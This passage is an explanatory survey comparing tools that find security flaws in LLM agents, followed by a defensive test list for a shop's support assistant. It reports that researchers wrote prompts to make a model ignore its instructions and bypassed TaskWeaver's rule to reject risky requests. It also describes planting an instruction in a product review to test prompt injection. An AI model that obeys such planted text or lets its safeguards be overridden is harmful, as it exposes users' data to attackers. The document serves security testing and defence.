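TaintP2X, from 2026, is a taint analyser that treats model replies as sources and tracks whether they reach any of 236 sinks. It recognises 97 standard functions for calling a model and uses another model to find the wrappers developers write around them. A model then reviews each report and discards those where outsiders can't influence the prompt or where a check seems sound.

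Agent Audit, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, scans configuration files as well as Python code. In the configuration files, it checks for overly broad file access, exposed environment variables and missing authentication. It follows data only within a single function, so it could fail to trace a file name that the kettle shop's receipt tool passed to a helper function to open.

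AgentLens, which Lv and colleagues used to audit five coding agents, builds a graph of an agent's parts and the calls between them. It labels each part with suspected weaknesses and existing protections, then looks for routes from outside input to a dangerous operation. For each route, a model writes a conversation of up to five turns, and AgentLens reports a flaw only if the running agent does something it shouldn't. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent.

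### What the tests found

| Tool | Test set | Correct findings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 44 call chains | 7 |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents with 828 sinks | 34 flaws | 0 |
| TaintP2X | 35 known flaws | 27 flaws | Not given |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 code repositories | 78 reports | 36 |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 40 flaws | 6 |
| AgentLens | 20 known flaws in OpenClaw | 15 flaws | 0 |

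These rows don't show which tool is best, because each team chose its own test set. For example, about 14 percent of LLMSmith's reports on frameworks were false alarms, but when the AgentFuzz team ran it on their 20 agents, about 97 percent of its reports were false (332 of 342).

In the comparisons that these teams published, each team's own tool came first, but sometimes the rival tool couldn't analyse much of the software being tested. He et al. report that AgentFuzz found 7 of their 35 known flaws. Their table shows that it couldn't analyse the software in 23 of those cases, mostly libraries such as LangChain, so it found 7 of the 12 flaws it could attempt.

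AgentFuzz reports detecting 97 percent of the flaws in the agents it tested, but 34 of the 35 flaws on its list were ones it had found itself. A better check was the paper's review of 83 randomly chosen sinks that the tool had passed as safe, one of which was vulnerable. At that rate, the tool would have missed about ten among all the sinks it passed, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate. In that case, the agent stored the attacker's text during one message and used it during the next, but AgentFuzz tests only single prompts.

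Liu, Zhang and colleagues were able to exploit all 34 of the flaws AgentFuzz found, though for 14 of them they had to write prompts that made the model ignore its instructions. The developers of one agent, TaskWeaver, had instructed its model to reject risky requests, and the team bypassed that instruction too.

TaintP2X produced 95 correct reports and 168 false ones before its model reviewed them. The review removed most of the false reports but also reduced the correct ones to 78. The team sent 40 of the tool's findings to developers, who confirmed seven. TaintP2X also missed some known flaws, including two described earlier, in LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` and LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever`, where a language model writes a database query.

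AgentLens's test on OpenClaw has the advantage that other people had already found the 20 flaws. But the training data for its model, Claude Opus 4.6, might have included descriptions of them, so the team also ran the model without AgentLens. The model alone found none of the flaws in one run and two in each of two others, which suggests that memorization explains little of the result.

Lv and colleagues also ran three of the tools on the same two programs and checked the findings by hand:

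| Program | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Agent Audit found 95 percent of the flaws in its own benchmark but no confirmed ones in Langflow, where its reports included dummy keys in test files. AgentLens counts a wider range of behaviour as a flaw than AgentFuzz, which looks only for an attacker's data reaching a dangerous operation (a sink) in the agent's own code. For example, AgentLens reported that a hostile coding standard can make Aider write insecure SQL for the user's project. Part of the gap between the two tools' results therefore comes from what each was built to find.

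### Which flaws each tool can find

| Flaw | Tools that look for it or have found it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model output run as code or commands | All five | Attacks that need several steps, except with AgentLens |
| Path traversal | TaintP2X and AgentLens; Agent Audit flags broad file access in configurations | AgentFuzz has no file-opening functions on its list of sinks |
| Unsafe deserialisation | No published finding from any of the five | Loading that happens inside a library |
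| Access to environment variables | Agent Audit, in configurations | Code that reads a variable while it runs |
| Missing ownership check | No published finding from any of the five | The tool doesn't know who owns what |

TaintP2X starts from model replies, so it isn't designed to find flaws that outsiders can reach without the model. Such flaws occurred in LangChain's prompt loader, which opened a file named in a configuration, and in LangGraph's history search, which took a filter name from a web request. An ordinary taint analyser is better for finding them, if the developer includes the library's code in the analysis and marks configurations and web requests as sources.

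Deserialisation needs the same treatment, with `pickle.load` and LangChain's `load` and `loads` as sinks. Searching the shop's own code for those names is a quick start, but it would miss the LangChain features that save and reload data internally.

To find exposed keys and customer records, developers often have to check whether a tool receives more data than it needs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists AgentRaft, which traces calls between an agent's tools to look for such overexposure.

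A missing ownership check is hard to find with taint analysis because nothing in the data looks wrong. Thread 2 is a valid thread, and the history page is meant to load threads. But the program never compares the thread's owner with the signed-in user. An analyser could report this only if someone had specified that threads have owners and which function checks ownership.

### A test list for the support assistant

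The kettle shop can cover these gaps with a few tests on a separate copy of the assistant. The copy should hold fake customers and keys, with a unique word planted in each place that should stay private. If "marmalade" appears only in Omar's conversation, any reply to Dana that contains it reveals a leak.

Most of these tests should call the tool or web address directly. If the developer tests through the chat window, the model may refuse or reword the request, and the test would then miss the fault.

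| Flaw | Test | Result that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Put a marker file beside the `uploads` folder. Request it by relative path, by absolute path and through a symbolic link | The receipt tool returns the marker |
| SSRF | Run a test page on a private address and list it in a sitemap that the assistant imports | The test page's log records a visit |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Put a dictionary with LangChain's marker, naming a fake environment variable, in a message's metadata. Save and reload it | The dictionary comes back changed or contains the variable's value |
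| Access to environment variables | Make the receipt reader list the names of its variables | The list includes a key that the reader doesn't need |
| SQL injection | Search the history with a filter name that contains a quotation mark | The database reports a syntax error, or another customer's conversation appears |
| Model-written queries | Log in to the database as the sales assistant. Try to read an address and delete a test order | The database allows either action |
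| Code injection | Give the calculator a call to Python's `len` function instead of a sum | The calculator returns the length |
| Missing ownership check | Sign in as Dana and try to read, continue and delete Omar's thread | The assistant does anything except refuse |

The syntax error in the SQL test counts as a fault even if no data appears, because it means the database treated part of the name as a command.

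Developers can automate most of these tests and run them whenever they update LangChain or change a tool. The first part of the ownership test might look like this:

```python
def test_dana_cannot_read_omars_thread():
    reply = signed_in_as("dana").get("/history/2")
    assert reply.status_code in (403, 404)
    assert "marmalade" not in reply.text
```

The two numbers are the standard web codes for "forbidden" and "not found". The same test should also run against the chat window's address.

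Some tests, such as those for prompt injection, have to go through the model. The developer can plant a product review containing an instruction to look up a test order, then sign in as Dana in a new session and ask about leaks. If the tool log shows that lookup, the assistant followed the planted instruction. One run without the lookup proves little because the model's responses vary. Even with the same graph, AgentLens confirmed seven flaws in some runs on Aider and eight in others, so the shop should repeat the question and vary its wording.

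The direct tests can miss flaws too. The LoLLMs calculator had Python's built-in functions disabled, so it would probably have rejected the call to `len`, yet Reiner ran arbitrary code through it. Developers should search a calculator's code and the libraries it uses for `eval` even if the calculator passes the test.
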